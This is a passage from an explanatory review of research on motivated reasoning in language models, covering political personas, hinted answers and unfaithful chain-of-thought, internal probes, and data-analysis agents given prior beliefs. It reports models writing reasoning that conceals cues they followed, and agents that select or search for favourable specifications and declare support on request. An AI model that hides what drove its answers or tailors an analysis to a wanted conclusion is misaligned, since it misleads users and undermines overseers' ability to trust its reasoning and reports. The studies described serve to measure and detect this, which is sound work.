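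For each experiment, the researchers averaged the answers in every condition and checked whether the conditions ranked in the same order for the models as for people. Their measure, Kendall's tau, is 1 when the two orders are identical and −1 when they are reversed. The highest value in any experiment was 0.53, for GPT-4o mini on the energy law. The same model scored −0.26 on drilling and immigration.

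The negative result is based on incomplete data. The researchers dropped a model from an experiment if more than 10% of its answers were missing in any condition, which removed 18 of the 40 combinations of model and experiment, including all four for Claude Haiku 4.5. Only three of the 22 remaining correlations were positive and statistically significant, but an experiment with few conditions has little power to detect agreement. For example, GPT-4o mini's correlation of 0.50 on fracking and nanotubes, from 12 conditions, was not significant.

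A model that doesn't show the human pattern isn't necessarily a sounder judge, either. In two of the experiments, people and models also rated the strength of the arguments on each side. People's opinions followed their ratings closely across conditions, with correlations of 0.79 and 0.90. The models' opinions followed their ratings less closely, with correlations from 0.38 to 0.77 in one experiment and from 0.19 to 0.66 in the other.

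Both studies can be right, because their manipulations work differently. A Democrat who expects to justify her party affiliation has one to protect, but a model with no assigned party may not, so the same cue may have no effect on it. A persona gives the model an affiliation directly. The studies also measured different things. Dash and colleagues scored answers against a correct reading of the evidence, while the replication compared how average opinions varied across 12 or 26 conditions in the model and in people. A model could easily fail to reproduce the human pattern even if its reading of evidence shifts with its assigned politics.

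One of the replication's own checks complicates this explanation. The researchers gave some models personas that matched the demographics of the people in the fracking and nanotube experiment, and the models still did not show the human pattern. The researchers take this to suggest that motivational cues don't affect models even with personas. The check is too coarse to show that, because left-leaning and right-leaning personas in a mixed sample can move in opposite directions and leave the average unchanged. It does count against the word "human-like" in the persona study's title. That leaves the narrower claim that an assigned political identity can shift how a model evaluates evidence, though not necessarily in the way political identity does in people.

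### Acting the part or misreading the table

The persona result also has a more innocent explanation. If a prompt tells a model to be a conservative Republican, and conservative Republicans tend to misread tables that favour gun bans, a model that misreads such a table is following its instructions. *Political Persuasion and Endorsement in Large Language Models* (2026), which compared left-leaning, right-leaning and neutral personas, warns that persona prompting is an experimental condition, not evidence that models have stable political beliefs.

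*When a Kindergartener Solves Calculus* (Sarapat, Ruangtanusak and colleagues, 2026) tested whether other roles lower models' performance, as they should if personas make models imitate human limitations. The researchers gave three small reasoning models 1,568 exam questions, from primary school to the end of secondary school. They told each model only that it was a kindergartener, a pupil at one of three kinds of school, a college student or a university teacher. Average accuracy stayed within 0.6 percentage points of accuracy without a role. On questions too hard for their role, the models still answered between 81% and 90% correctly, often in a childish voice.

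When the prompt told the models to answer "idk" to anything beyond the role's ability, accuracy on the exam questions that were too hard for the role fell from 84% to 37% for Gemma and from 90% to 43% for Qwen, but barely changed for OLMo. So these models don't imitate a role's ignorance unless instructed to, which makes it less likely that a political persona's errors come from faithfully imitating how voters handle numbers. It seems more likely that the persona supplies the conclusion and the answer follows from it, since the training text contains many Republicans saying that gun bans fail. This evidence is limited, because exam questions have no partisan side and the models were small.

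The skin-cream table is an easy way to check this. Most people misread it, whatever their politics, so a model that fully imitated an ordinary partisan would misread it too. A model that reads it perfectly and errs only on unwelcome gun tables is imitating the partisanship but not the difficulty with ratios.

A persona may also change what a model says without much changing what it represents as true. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) tested for this in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* They used *probes*, small classifiers trained to read a property off a model's internal activations, in this case whether a statement is true. Their models played ten historical figures, such as Darwin, and five general types from past eras. The test statements included false ones the character would have accepted, such as that an invisible aether carries light waves, and false ones on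 the same topics that the character would have rejected.

When given a prompt describing the character, Llama 3.3 70B identified itself as that character in every test, but the probe's scores for the character's false beliefs shifted only slightly towards true and stayed close to its scores for the other falsehoods. The researchers also had models assert one of these beliefs, then challenged them with "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." Models fine-tuned on a character's answers defended the belief 14% of the time, and models given only a prompt defended it less often. The fine-tuned models often backed down while staying in character.

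This favours the role-play explanation, but doesn't establish it for a table of numbers. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that their probes may track how plausible or coherent a statement is instead of whether the model treats it as true. The statements they used also concern facts that appear many times in training data. A model has already learned an answer about the aether before it is given a persona, but it has to use the prompt to work out what the gun table shows, with the persona already in place.

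To separate the two explanations, one could start with tables that a model reads correctly without a persona, then add the persona and ask for the two rates before the verdict. A persona that gives 74.8% and 83.6% but says the ban worked has read the table correctly and is arguing for its side. If it works out the rates only when the raw count of 223 favors an unwelcome answer, and otherwise relies on that count, its reading is impaired in the way Kahan and colleagues describe. Asking for the rates may itself prevent the error, so one should ask only for the verdict in some runs.

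A second set of runs would keep the persona and the table but end by asking the model to drop the role and say what the experiment showed. Errors that still favoured the assigned politics would be hard to explain as role-play. Correct answers would be less conclusive, because the model could reread the table in the prompt. A probe trained on neutral tables to detect which row has the higher rate could help, provided that it also worked on gun-control tables without a persona. If the probe still identified the correct row when the model answered wrongly in persona, that would be good evidence of role-play.

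The failure of the debiasing prompts fits either explanation. An instruction to be objective might not repair an impaired reading of the evidence, and a model that is playing a partisan may treat the instruction as addressed to the character, who probably already considers himself objective.

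## A hinted answer and the reasoning written to fit it

A persona only implies which conclusion would be welcome. Researchers can also put the answer itself in the prompt as a hint and compare what a model writes with and without it. Miles Turpin and colleagues did this in 2023 in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, and many later experiments follow their design. In one version, each multiple-choice question came after a few solved examples whose correct option was always (A). In another, the user suggested an answer. Both cues changed models' answers, and the models then wrote reasoning that supported the new answer without mentioning the cue.

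In *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-3.5 with nine cues. On a question about oil spills, GPT-3.5 wrote without a cue that a spill usually reduces the nutrients available, which supported option A. With a cue for option B, it wrote that oil can break down and leave plants with more nutrients.

The researchers measured how much more often GPT-3.5 chose a particular wrong answer when a cue pointed to it. The increase was 23 percentage points when the user suggested the answer, 67 points when the prompt contained an argument for it, and 52 points when a black square marked it after squares had marked the right answers in the examples. The researchers also read 1,040 answers that agreed with a cue. The reasoning never mentioned most types of cue, and GPT-3.5 mentioned a suggestion or an argument in only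 4% of cases. Checking the logic often would not have revealed the bias either, since 27% of all its responses on the MMLU exam contained biased reasoning that was logically valid and supported the answer.

Chua and colleagues reduced the effect by fine-tuning GPT-3.5. They took reasoning that the model had written without a cue and trained it to write the same reasoning when the prompt also contained a user's suggestion. The effect of suggestions fell from 23 points to 3, and the average effect of eight cues absent from the training fell from 43 to 27. The trained model was no more likely to mention the suggestions it still followed, and none of the answers that the researchers read mentioned them.

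### What newer models disclose

Reasoning models, trained to reason at length before answering, disclose some cues more often than ordinary models do. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, compared three of them with ordinary models. They kept only the cases where a model changed its answer to the cued option, and a model judge decided whether the reasoning gave the cue as a cause of the change. Merely repeating the cue did not count. Cues changed roughly 10% to 30% of the reasoning models' answers, while random variation and small differences in wording changed 1% to 5%.

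| Cue | DeepSeek-R1 | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | QwQ-32B-Preview | Best ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A Stanford professor's opinion | 59% | 68% | 47% | 13% |
| A black square beside the answer | 25% | 35% | 17% | 3% |
| A long argument for the answer | 34% | 47% | 16% | 2% |
| An answer inserted as the model's own | 6% | 0% | 10% | 0% |

When a user said "I don't think that is right. Are you sure?", models that changed their answer almost never gave the user's doubt as the reason.

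Chua and Evans suspect that training explains the difference. Developers of ordinary models often reward the whole text, including the reasoning, whereas DeepSeek rewarded R1 mainly for correct final answers. In what they call indirect evidence, the researchers had GPT-4o score pairs of answers in place of a real reward model, and it gave higher scores to the ones that left out the cue. Howe and Carroll (2025) report in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts* that reinforcement learning can also produce motivated reasoning.

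Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, tested 12 open-weight reasoning models on 498 questions, using hints that always pointed to a wrong answer. With the five hints that consisted of added text, models switched to the hinted answer 10,276 times, in about a third of runs. Claude Sonnet 4, acting as judge, found that the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 70% of these cases, ranging from 40% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 90% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The other 30%, where the judge found no acknowledgement, made up about one in ten of all runs with such a hint.

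These rates depend heavily on the judge. Young also used a second method, which searched for telltale phrases and passed only the unclear cases to three model judges:

| Hint | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to phrase search and panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model's supposed earlier answer | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor's opinion | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| An answer key in the question's metadata | 69.9% | 60.4% |
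| The answer an automatic grader expects | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| An answer from unauthorized access | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The professor's opinion has the second-lowest rate when Sonnet judges whether the answer depended on the hint, but the highest when a phrase search accepts any text such as "the professor said". The wording of the hints also matters. Young found a rate of 75% for DeepSeek-R1. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues had used less explicit hints and reported 39% for the same model and 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

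People who see only a model's final answer are much less likely to see the hint mentioned. By a rough keyword count, the hint appeared in about 88% of reasoning traces and about 29% of final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young takes this to suggest that models systematically suppress acknowledgement of the hint. A simpler explanation is that final answers are short and leave out most of the reasoning, including the hint.

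Anthropic has reported that recent Claude models hardly use such hints any more. The post *hint based cot faithfulness evals still mostly work*, on work at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, disputes this. It covers 30 models, including Claude Fable 5 and several versions of GPT-5.6. All of them still followed hints, though less often when the hint was wrong. Wrong suggestions from a user had almost no effect on Claude Sonnet 4.5, but it followed a marker beside a wrong option on 24% of questions, and followed leaked grading code even more often. The GPT-5.6 models followed wrong hints relatively often and rarely mentioned them, but OpenAI shows only a summary of their reasoning, which may have left out the mentions. An automated system ran the experiments, and the post's author is about 85% confident in the basic conclusions.

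All 30 models acknowledged wrong hints more often than correct ones, with a median difference of 34 percentage points. Part of the difference arises because a model given a correct hint may work out the answer without using the hint, in which case it has nothing to disclose. The difference fell to 19 points after the researchers removed the questions that a model sometimes answered correctly without a hint.

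### Probes that predict a switch

Even when the written reasoning hides a hint's influence, the model's internal activations may show it. *Detecting Motivated Reasoning in the Internal Representations of Language Models*, a 2025 NeurIPS workshop paper, tested this on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with MMLU questions. The researchers looked at cases where the model switched to a hinted answer without mentioning the hint. Early in the reasoning, their probes could predict whether the model would follow the hint. At the end, the probes could detect whether its answer had depended on the hint.

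*Catching rationalization in the act* extends the method to three small open models (Qwen3-8B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 4B) and four sets of questions, and starts before the model has written any reasoning. The procedure is as follows:

1. Ask the question without a hint and record the answer, say A.
2. Ask it again once for each option, with a hint pointing to that option. The hint is an expert's opinion, an answer inserted as the model's own, or a tag marking the correct choice.
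3. Label each result. If the hint points to B and the model switches to B, the case is *motivated*. If the model stays with A, it is *resistant*. If the hint points to A and the model answers A, the case is *aligned*.
4. For expert and tag hints, discard the cases whose reasoning contains the word "hint", "expert" or "metadata", so that the probe has to find what the text leaves out.
5. Record the activations just before the reasoning starts and again when it ends, train a probe to predict the label from them, and test it on new questions.

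The probe compares each new set of activations x with the training examples x′, using a measure of similarity:

K(x, x′) = exp(−√[(x − x′)ᵀ M (x − x′)] / L)

The matrix M determines how much each direction in the activations counts, and L determines how quickly similarity falls with distance. After each of ten rounds of training, the method updates M to give more weight to the directions that change the prediction most.

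The researchers report accuracy as an AUC, the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen motivated case higher than a randomly chosen other case, so guessing gives 50%. Before any reasoning, the probes distinguished motivated cases from all others with an AUC of 65% to 82%. They could therefore only partly predict, from the model's state after reading the prompt, whether it would switch.

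After the reasoning, resistant cases are easy to spot because the answer differs from the hint. Motivated and aligned cases are harder to tell apart because both end with the hinted answer. The researchers gave this task to GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model, which read the prompt with its hint, the full reasoning and the answer. Probes applied before the reasoning did about as well as GPT-5 nano, and probes applied afterwards did clearly better for Qwen and Gemma and slightly better for Llama. The probes had an advantage because they were trained on thousands of labelled cases from the same model and the same kind of hint, while GPT-5 nano had only instructions. A stronger reader, or one trained on the same labels, might match the probes.

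It is also uncertain whether the probes detect the hint's influence or only its presence. A model can represent a hint without being influenced by it. At the end of the reasoning, a separate probe identified the hinted option more than 86% of the time in Qwen and Gemma, even in cases where the model had not followed the hint. In one test on Qwen, this probe's accuracy was 99% at the start of the reasoning, close to chance in the middle, and 95% at the end. The researchers suggest that the model returns to the hint as it approaches its answer.

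A probe could also separate motivated from aligned cases by detecting whether the hint is correct. Suppose a model answers 80% of four-option questions correctly without help, and is equally likely to switch to any hinted option. The hint is then correct in 80% of aligned cases but only about 7% of motivated ones. A detector using only the hint's correctness would score an AUC of about 87%. The researchers acknowledge that models may process correct and misleading hints differently, and that they don't know which features their probes use. Testing the probes only on wrong hints would remove this shortcut.

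Changing the activations gives better evidence about causes than reading them. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought*, did this without any hints. They used five small models and four kinds of yes-or-no question, and computed a direction from the activations just before the reasoning:

w = average activations before "yes" answers − average activations before "no" answers

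The alignment between a new question's activations and w predicted the final answer almost perfectly on questions about anachronisms and social conduct. An answer is harder to predict when the model has to work it out. The AUC was only 69% to 88% on logic problems, where writing out the reasoning helped most. For example, it raised Gemma 2 9B's accuracy from 65% to 90%.

Cox and colleagues then added a multiple of w to the activations during the reasoning, pushing the model away from an answer it had got right. This reversed more than half of the answers. Pushing equally hard in a random direction also reversed some, because it eventually reduced the models to guessing, but w always reversed more. Many of the altered models invented a false premise that supported the new answer. Others stated true premises and drew a conclusion that didn't follow. These results support the idea that a model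 can settle on an answer and then write reasoning to fit it, at least in small models on easy questions. Neither kind of push had much effect on a reasoning model.

*Ordinary LLMs Implicitly Take Reasoning Steps*, a news summary of an Anthropic experiment, describes a similar case in a larger model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. Researchers gave the model a difficult problem with an expected solution and asked it to check the solution. The model wrote reasoning that justified a wrong solution, and a trace of its internal steps showed that it had worked backwards from the solution it was given.

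### Writing reasons and using them

A model can also favour an answer before anybody hints at one. Wan, Jia and Li (2025), in *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, study this by splitting the process into two stages. For a question Q, the model first writes reasons R and then uses them to choose an answer A. If it starts with a belief B, the probability of a given set of reasons and answer is:

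P(A, R | Q, B) = P(R | Q, B) × P(A | Q, R, B)

The first factor covers writing the reasons and the second covers using them. B appears in both, so an initial belief can influence the reasons, how the model uses them, or both.

Nobody can observe B directly. Wan and colleagues estimate it from the probabilities that the model gives to the n options when it has to answer at once, and measure its strength by their entropy, scaled to lie between 0 and 1:

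H = −(1 / log n) × Σ P(A<sub>i</sub> | Q) log P(A<sub>i</sub> | Q)

A model that spreads its probability evenly over five options has an entropy of 1. One that gives 90% to one option and 2.5% to each of the others has an entropy of 0.29, which counts as a strong belief.

Their main analysis uses Mistral 7B on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge. When the model's first belief was strong, it wrote shorter reasons, concentrated on one answer, and explained less about why the others were wrong. Its reasons also supported its first answer more often. In the second stage, the quality of the reasons had less influence on the final answer when the belief was strong. As a result, when the model was confident in a wrong first answer, its final answer tended to be wrong too.

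By Bayes' rule, the error is mainly in the first stage. If a strong belief produces supporting reasons whether or not it is true, those reasons have a likelihood ratio of 1 for anyone who already knows the belief is held. A model should therefore give them little weight, because becoming more confident after writing them would count the same evidence twice.

Reasons from another model are different, since they come from a different starting belief. Wan and colleagues had one model write reasons and another use them. They chose questions where the reasons were sufficient to answer the question but contradicted the second model's first answer, and counted how often the second model adopted the answer that the reasons supported:

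| Test | Reasons from | Answer from | Strong first belief | Medium | Weak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | Mistral 7B | OLMo 2 7B | 50.0% | 63.6% | 77.6% |
| CommonsenseQA | OLMo 2 7B | Mistral 7B | 51.0% | 71.8% | 83.3% |
| SocialIQA | Mistral 7B | OLMo 2 7B | 41.7% | 42.5% | 56.5% |
| SocialIQA | OLMo 2 7B | Mistral 7B | 38.0% | 56.7% | 69.8% |

Strong beliefs clearly made the models harder to persuade, but this may not be confirmation bias, because a sound reader with a strong belief should also need more evidence to change its answer. The score measures agreement with the reasons, not accuracy, so a model that correctly rejected a bad argument would lose points. Separating bias from justified confidence would require reporting separate results for cases where the first answer was right and cases where it was wrong.

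Wan and colleagues also use a model's first beliefs to explain why written reasoning helps more on some tasks than on others. Reasoning lowered Mistral's accuracy on CommonsenseQA from 71% to 69% but raised it from 22% to 34% on algebra problems, where the model presumably had no strong first belief. The pattern is less regular in other models. Supplying the relevant facts for a set of general questions should reduce the influence of prior belief and so make reasoning more helpful. It increased the benefit of reasoning from 3.5 points to 7.4 for Mistral but reduced it from 3.5 points to 2.6 for OLMo.

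### Reasoning that is biased but open about it

Reasoning is *unfaithful* if it misrepresents what led to the answer. Unfaithfulness and motivated inference can each occur without the other. In one answer from Chua and Evans's experiment, Gemini wrote that it would work backwards from the professor's answer of 4.6 millitesla. That is motivated inference, but it counts as faithful because the model disclosed the cue. Conversely, a model may arrive at an answer immediately and then write a sound derivation that played no part in choosing it. That reasoning is unfaithful, even though nothing biased the answer.

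Tests that count acknowledgements therefore measure whether a model discloses a hint, not whether its judgment is sound. Following a hint can even be reasonable. If a black square has marked every correct answer so far, it is good evidence about the next one, and an expert's or a user's opinion can be good evidence too. But a reader learns nothing about oil spills or magnetic fields from such a cue, and an argument about the subject that the model wrote only because of the cue can make it seem otherwise. The reader can discount that argument only if the model names the cue.

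A mention of the hint can also wrongly suggest that the model relied on it. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) points out that a model may bring up the hint only in a final check, after reasoning that did not depend on it. The paper also argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. For instance, a hint might draw a model's attention to a fact it had overlooked, and that fact might justify the answer. The written reasoning would leave out how the model came to consider the fact but would still give the real basis for its choice.

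All these experiments use questions with a short list of possible answers, so the researchers can name the favoured answer in a hint and count how often the model switches to it. Open-ended work often has no single point at which a model switches. A favoured conclusion can affect many small choices, each with an ordinary justification.

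## Data-analysis agents given a prior belief

Data analysis requires many choices that can affect the result. To test whether immigration reduces public support for the welfare state, for example, an analyst has to decide what counts as support, how to measure immigration, which countries and years to include, which other differences to control for, and what statistical model to fit. Statisticians call one complete set of these choices a *specification*. Two defensible specifications can give opposite answers on the same data, so an analyst who favours one answer has many chances to drift towards it.

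In a study published in 2022, 73 research teams investigated this question using data from the International Social Survey Programme. Between 1985 and 2016, the programme asked people in dozens of countries whether their government should provide jobs, health care, housing and other support. An analyst can use any one of six of these survey questions or combine several, and measure immigration by the share of residents born abroad (the stock) or by recent net arrivals (the flow). The teams' estimates ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive.

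George Borjas and Nate Breznau reanalysed these results in 2026 and found that the estimates tended to agree with the teams' own views. According to *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues, 2026), anti-immigration teams tended to combine the stock with a narrower set of countries and a single survey question, while pro-immigration teams tended to use the flow, with more countries, a combined scale or a more elaborate model.

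This pattern doesn't prove that the beliefs caused the choices, since researchers with different politics may also differ in training. Human teams also rarely record the analyses they try and drop. Data-analysis agents avoid both problems. They are language models that write and run code, read the output and decide what to try next, so researchers can assign them a belief and log every specification they fit.

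### Opposite beliefs on the same data

Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, did this with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Claude Sonnet 4.6. Besides the immigration question, they asked whether coffee affects health, whether social media affects teenagers' mental health, and whether the ratio of two groups of gut bacteria affects body mass index. Each question had a real dataset and two opposed personas. For immigration and coffee, one persona believed the effect was good and the other believed it was bad. For the other two questions, one persona believed there was an effect and the other doubted it.

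Each persona was a short paragraph that stated a prior belief and ended with an instruction to analyse the data rigorously. None included an instruction to reach a particular result. Twenty agents per persona each worked through ten rounds. In each round, an agent fitted ten specifications and could see all its earlier results. At the end, each agent chose one of its 100 specifications as its main finding.

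For immigration, each estimate is the change in the probability that a person supports government provision when immigrants' share of the population rises by one percentage point. The pro-immigration agents' estimates averaged 0.020 higher than the anti-immigration agents' estimates. Among the 42 human teams with a stated position, the gap was 0.028, so the agents reproduced 72% of it (calculated from unrounded figures). Both gaps are large for this question, since the median estimate was only −0.0017 when the researchers later pooled 4,392 specifications, including some from agents with no assigned belief.

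The average gap in Z-statistics was also wider between the two agent personas (5.7) than between the two groups of human teams (0.6). A Z-statistic is an estimate divided by its standard error, and researchers usually call a result statistically significant when Z is above about 2 or below −2. Each agent's analysis took about 15 minutes and cost about $1.68.

The other three questions showed the same pattern. Opposed personas also produced similar gaps when the researchers replaced Claude Code with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, running GPT-5.4.

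Miao and colleagues then repeated the immigration experiment on a null input, a dataset built so that the effect is absent. They reshuffled the immigration figures among roughly 107 combinations of country and survey year and left everything else unchanged. The personas still disagreed in the expected direction, with a gap of 0.008.

This is possible because shuffling removes the real link but leaves chance patterns, and an agent that fits many specifications will find some of them. Suppose that an agent's estimates varied independently around zero with a standard deviation *s*. The largest of ten would average about 1.5*s*, and the largest of 100 about 2.5*s*. Two agents that reported opposite extremes of 100 estimates would be about 5*s* apart on average, even with no effect in the data. Real specifications share most of their respondents, so their estimates vary together and the actual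 range is narrower.

Miao and colleagues take the shuffled result to suggest that the divergence comes from analytical choices rather than signal in the data. That explains the gap of 0.008 on the shuffled data, but the gap was two and a half times as large on the real data, probably because real associations gave the agents more to choose from. The agents' conclusions therefore reflected both arbitrary choices and selection among real patterns.

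### Searching and then choosing

Since the agents logged everything, the researchers could see when the gap opened. In the first round, opposed personas got nearly identical average results on all four questions. The gap then widened over the following rounds, and widened again when the agents chose their main finding. The researchers split the final gap accordingly:

final gap = gap in round 1 + (gap in round 10 − gap in round 1) + (final gap − gap in round 10)

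They call the second term exploration and the third selection, and both contributed substantially on every question. The split probably understates selection, because the agents chose from all 100 specifications, and the average gap over all of them was smaller than the gap in round 10.

In the immigration data, exploration affected the estimates largely through the choice between measuring immigration as a stock or a flow. Specifications that used the flow had about five times the odds of giving a positive estimate, after adjusting for the other choices, while those that used the stock had about a ninth of the odds. The pro-immigration agents had 2.2 times the odds of using the flow. More generally, the more often an option led to positive estimates, the more the pro-immigration agents tended to use it compared with the anti-immigration agents (a rank correlation of 0.72). The two personas'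 specifications still overlapped a great deal.

In the logs, two agents also interpreted the same evidence in opposite ways. Both had fitted a simple model that pooled all countries and found slightly negative estimates. The anti-immigration agent described them as "consistently negative" and noted that immigration was associated with less support for welfare. The pro-immigration agent called the estimates mostly non-significant, wrote that the approach "likely suffers from cross-country confounds", and planned to compare each country with itself over time instead.

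Neither reading is unreasonable. Countries with many immigrants differ from others in many ways, and any careful analyst might worry about that. An agent would show bias if it raised the worry only when the estimate was unwelcome, as Kahan's skilled partisans did with the gun table. The quoted passages can't settle whether that happened here, because nobody gave the pro-immigration agent a positive estimate from the same model. Its remedy, comparing countries with themselves, was also not an obvious way to get the answer it wanted, since it made a positive result somewhat less likely across the pooled specifications.

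### What a review of the report can catch

Miao and colleagues had an AI reviewer running on GPT-5.4 check each of the 160 main findings for errors serious enough to make the estimate untrustworthy. It passed 137 of them (86%), about as many from each side, and the gaps above come from those alone. People with doctoral-level training in statistics also reviewed 40 of the analyses, with three reviewers per analysis, without knowing that agents had produced them. For 31 of the 40, a majority of the reviewers passed the analysis.

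The pass rates are more convincing than the reviewers' ability to pick out the bad analyses. The AI reviewer and the human majority agreed on 28 of 40 cases. If the AI reviewer passed these 40 at its overall rate of 86%, two unrelated sets of verdicts would agree just as often:

0.86 × 0.78 + 0.14 × 0.22 ≈ 0.70

The human reviewers did not agree closely with one another either, scoring 0.30 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Before the review, another agent had repaired faulty statistical inference, so the 86% does not describe the agents' unaided work.

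Even a perfect reviewer would have missed the bias, because the reviewers saw a description of only one specification and not the 99 that the agent had passed over. *Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026) distinguishes an analyst who fails to find the truth from one who lets something other than the evidence shape the conclusion. A review of the methods mostly tests for the first failure. To measure the second, Miao and colleagues propose comparing a reported result with the range of results that agents get from the same data.

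### Studies in which belief did little

*Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) reports a larger experiment, with 4,946 runs on four models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and two versions of Qwen3. The agents tested whether football referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players, whether AI assistance slows programmers down, and whether people who watch more television news hold policy views that fit their declared ideology more closely. The researchers fixed in advance the quantity every agent had to estimate, but left the data cleaning, controls and statistical model to the agent.

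Each agent worked under one of five framings. One was neutral, one described the hypothesis as probably false, and one described it as true. The other two explicitly asked for supporting results, and the stronger of these made that the overriding goal. Agents declared the hypothesis supported in a larger share of runs under the stronger request than under the sceptical framing, and the gap ranged from 34 percentage points for television news to 66 for AI assistance.

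Most of that difference came from the explicit requests. Describing the hypothesis as true rather than false changed the verdicts only modestly, and the p-values under these two framings were mostly indistinguishable from those under the neutral one.

A separate AI auditor read the full transcript of every run, including the code and intermediate results. It rejected 21% to 23% of runs under the neutral and belief framings, and more than half of those under the two requests for support. Removing the rejected runs narrowed the gap in verdicts but did not close it. Unlike the reviewers in Miao's study, the auditor could see how the agent searched for its result. It rejected runs about as often under the belief framings as under the neutral one, but the belief framings also had little effect.

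An earlier study by Asher and colleagues, *Do Claude Code and Codex P-Hack?* (2026), gave two coding agents four published political science datasets with little or no effect in them. Balani and Panda (2026) summarize the results in *Reporting Under Pressure*. The agents' estimates stayed stable under ordinary prompting, and the agents refused direct requests for significant results, calling them scientific misconduct. But they did search for significant results when the request presented this as respectable statistical practice. How much they inflated the results depended on how much freedom each original study's design left them.

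Alizadeh and colleagues used the same immigration data as Miao and colleagues, with newer models: Claude Code on Opus 4.7 and Codex on GPT-5.5. Each agent completed 20 runs with no added text, 20 with a sentence saying that it believed immigration strongly reduces support for social policies and so favoured tougher immigration laws, and 20 with a request to select results that fitted the hypothesis. Every run ended with a verdict on whether the data supported the hypothesis:

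| Runs that declared support | No added text | Stated belief | Request for supporting results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 2 of 20 | 5 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Codex | 3 of 20 | 4 of 20 | 5 of 20 |

The stated belief changed which countries, controls and models the agents used, but it did not move the estimates in the believed direction. The average estimate went from −0.008 to −0.007 standard deviations for both agents. The agents' choices also didn't shift in the same way as those of anti-immigration researchers. The verdicts are less conclusive because, with 20 runs per condition, Claude Code's rise from 2 to 5 runs is compatible with anything from a small fall to an increase of almost 40 percentage points.

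Claude Code responded very differently to the request for supporting results. The share of its verdicts that supported the hypothesis rose from 10% to 90%, while the share of its estimates that were negative and significant rose only from 18.7% to 26.0%, a change within the margin of error. If the hypothesis is false, this request produced false support 90% of the time, so a "support" verdict has a likelihood ratio of at most 100/90, or about 1.1. Alizadeh and colleagues' subtitle describes the agents as "empirically consistent, interpretively vulnerable".

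The second half of that phrase fits Claude Code but not Codex, whose verdicts barely moved. The contrast between estimates and interpretation is also less sharp than it looks. An unsteered Claude Code run contained about 53 estimates, of which roughly ten were already negative and significant. The agent could therefore declare support by relying on the estimates that suited, without changing any of them, which Miao and colleagues would call selection.

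Alizadeh and colleagues attribute the change in verdicts to missing decision rules. The agents had to write a plan before analysing anything, and some plans included a rule for what would count as support, for example at least four of six estimates being negative and significant. With the request, 8 of Claude Code's 20 plans contained such a rule, compared with 11 without the request. Missing rules can't be the whole explanation, because at least 6 of those 8 runs declared support anyway, while none of the 11 did. The larger change was in the conclusions. Only two cited the plan's rule, down from ten, so a rule written in advance gives little protection if the agent can leave it out of the conclusion.

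### Why the results differ

Explicit requests can clearly steer some agents. Whether a stated belief is enough on its own is still in dispute, and the three experiments that log the agents' work differ in several ways at once:

| | Miao and colleagues | Bertran and colleagues | Alizadeh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 | Sonnet 4.5, Haiku 4.5, two Qwen3 models | Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 |
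| Beliefs compared | For and against | Hypothesis true and hypothesis false | Against immigration and none |
| Order of work | Ten rounds, each after seeing earlier results | Up to the agent, within 60 minutes | Written plan first, then analysis |
| Result compared | The one estimate chosen as main finding | Verdict and p-value | Average of all estimates, and verdict |
| Effect of belief | Large | Modest | None detected |

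The choice of model explains little by itself. The models that moved most were newer than Bertran's and older than Alizadeh's, so newer models were not simply more resistant or more easily led. Individual models may still differ, as Claude Code and Codex did under the explicit request.

Freedom to define the question does not seem to explain the difference, although it is a more natural candidate because Bertran and colleagues fixed the quantity to estimate and found little effect. In a further check, Miao and colleagues made every agent estimate the effect of the immigrant stock on a combined scale of welfare support, and still found similar gaps between the personas. The remaining freedom over samples, controls and models was apparently enough to produce them. With little enough freedom, the gaps would presumably disappear. When Bertran and colleagues gave their agents the full published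 specification of one human team in the referee study, the new estimates clustered around that team's result, even though the agents could depart from the specification.

The number of specifications tried doesn't distinguish well between the studies that found an effect of belief and those that didn't, either. In Alizadeh and colleagues' study, Claude Code fitted about 53 specifications per run, and belief had no detectable effect on the estimates. Miao's agents had fitted 50 by the fifth round, when their gap was already opening.

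It seems to matter more whether the agent can see its results before deciding what to try next. Alizadeh's agents had to finish their plan before running anything, then carry it out as written, and were explicitly told not to tune the results. Miao's agents were in much the same position in the first round, when opposed personas also got nearly the same results. The two studies therefore agree about this stage and disagree about what happens afterwards, which Alizadeh and colleagues largely prevented.

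Bertran's results fit this explanation less well, because those agents could look at their results and revise. One difference is that they did not have to keep revising, while Miao's agents had to refine their approach nine times and then name a single main finding, which gives a weak preference many chances to affect the result.

Besides giving the agent a view of immigration, Miao's persona paragraph told it that it approached empirical analysis from this perspective and trusted its own judgment about which findings were credible. Every round then began with a request to recall its perspective. The researchers call this "belief-only priming", which is fair in that no prompt asked for a particular result. But an agent reminded of its perspective ten times may reasonably treat the reminders as an instruction to use it, so some of the gap may be role-play of the kind that also complicates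 the gun-control results. Bertran's framing in favour of the hypothesis was strongly worded too, but it appeared only once and asked the agent to keep to sound practice.

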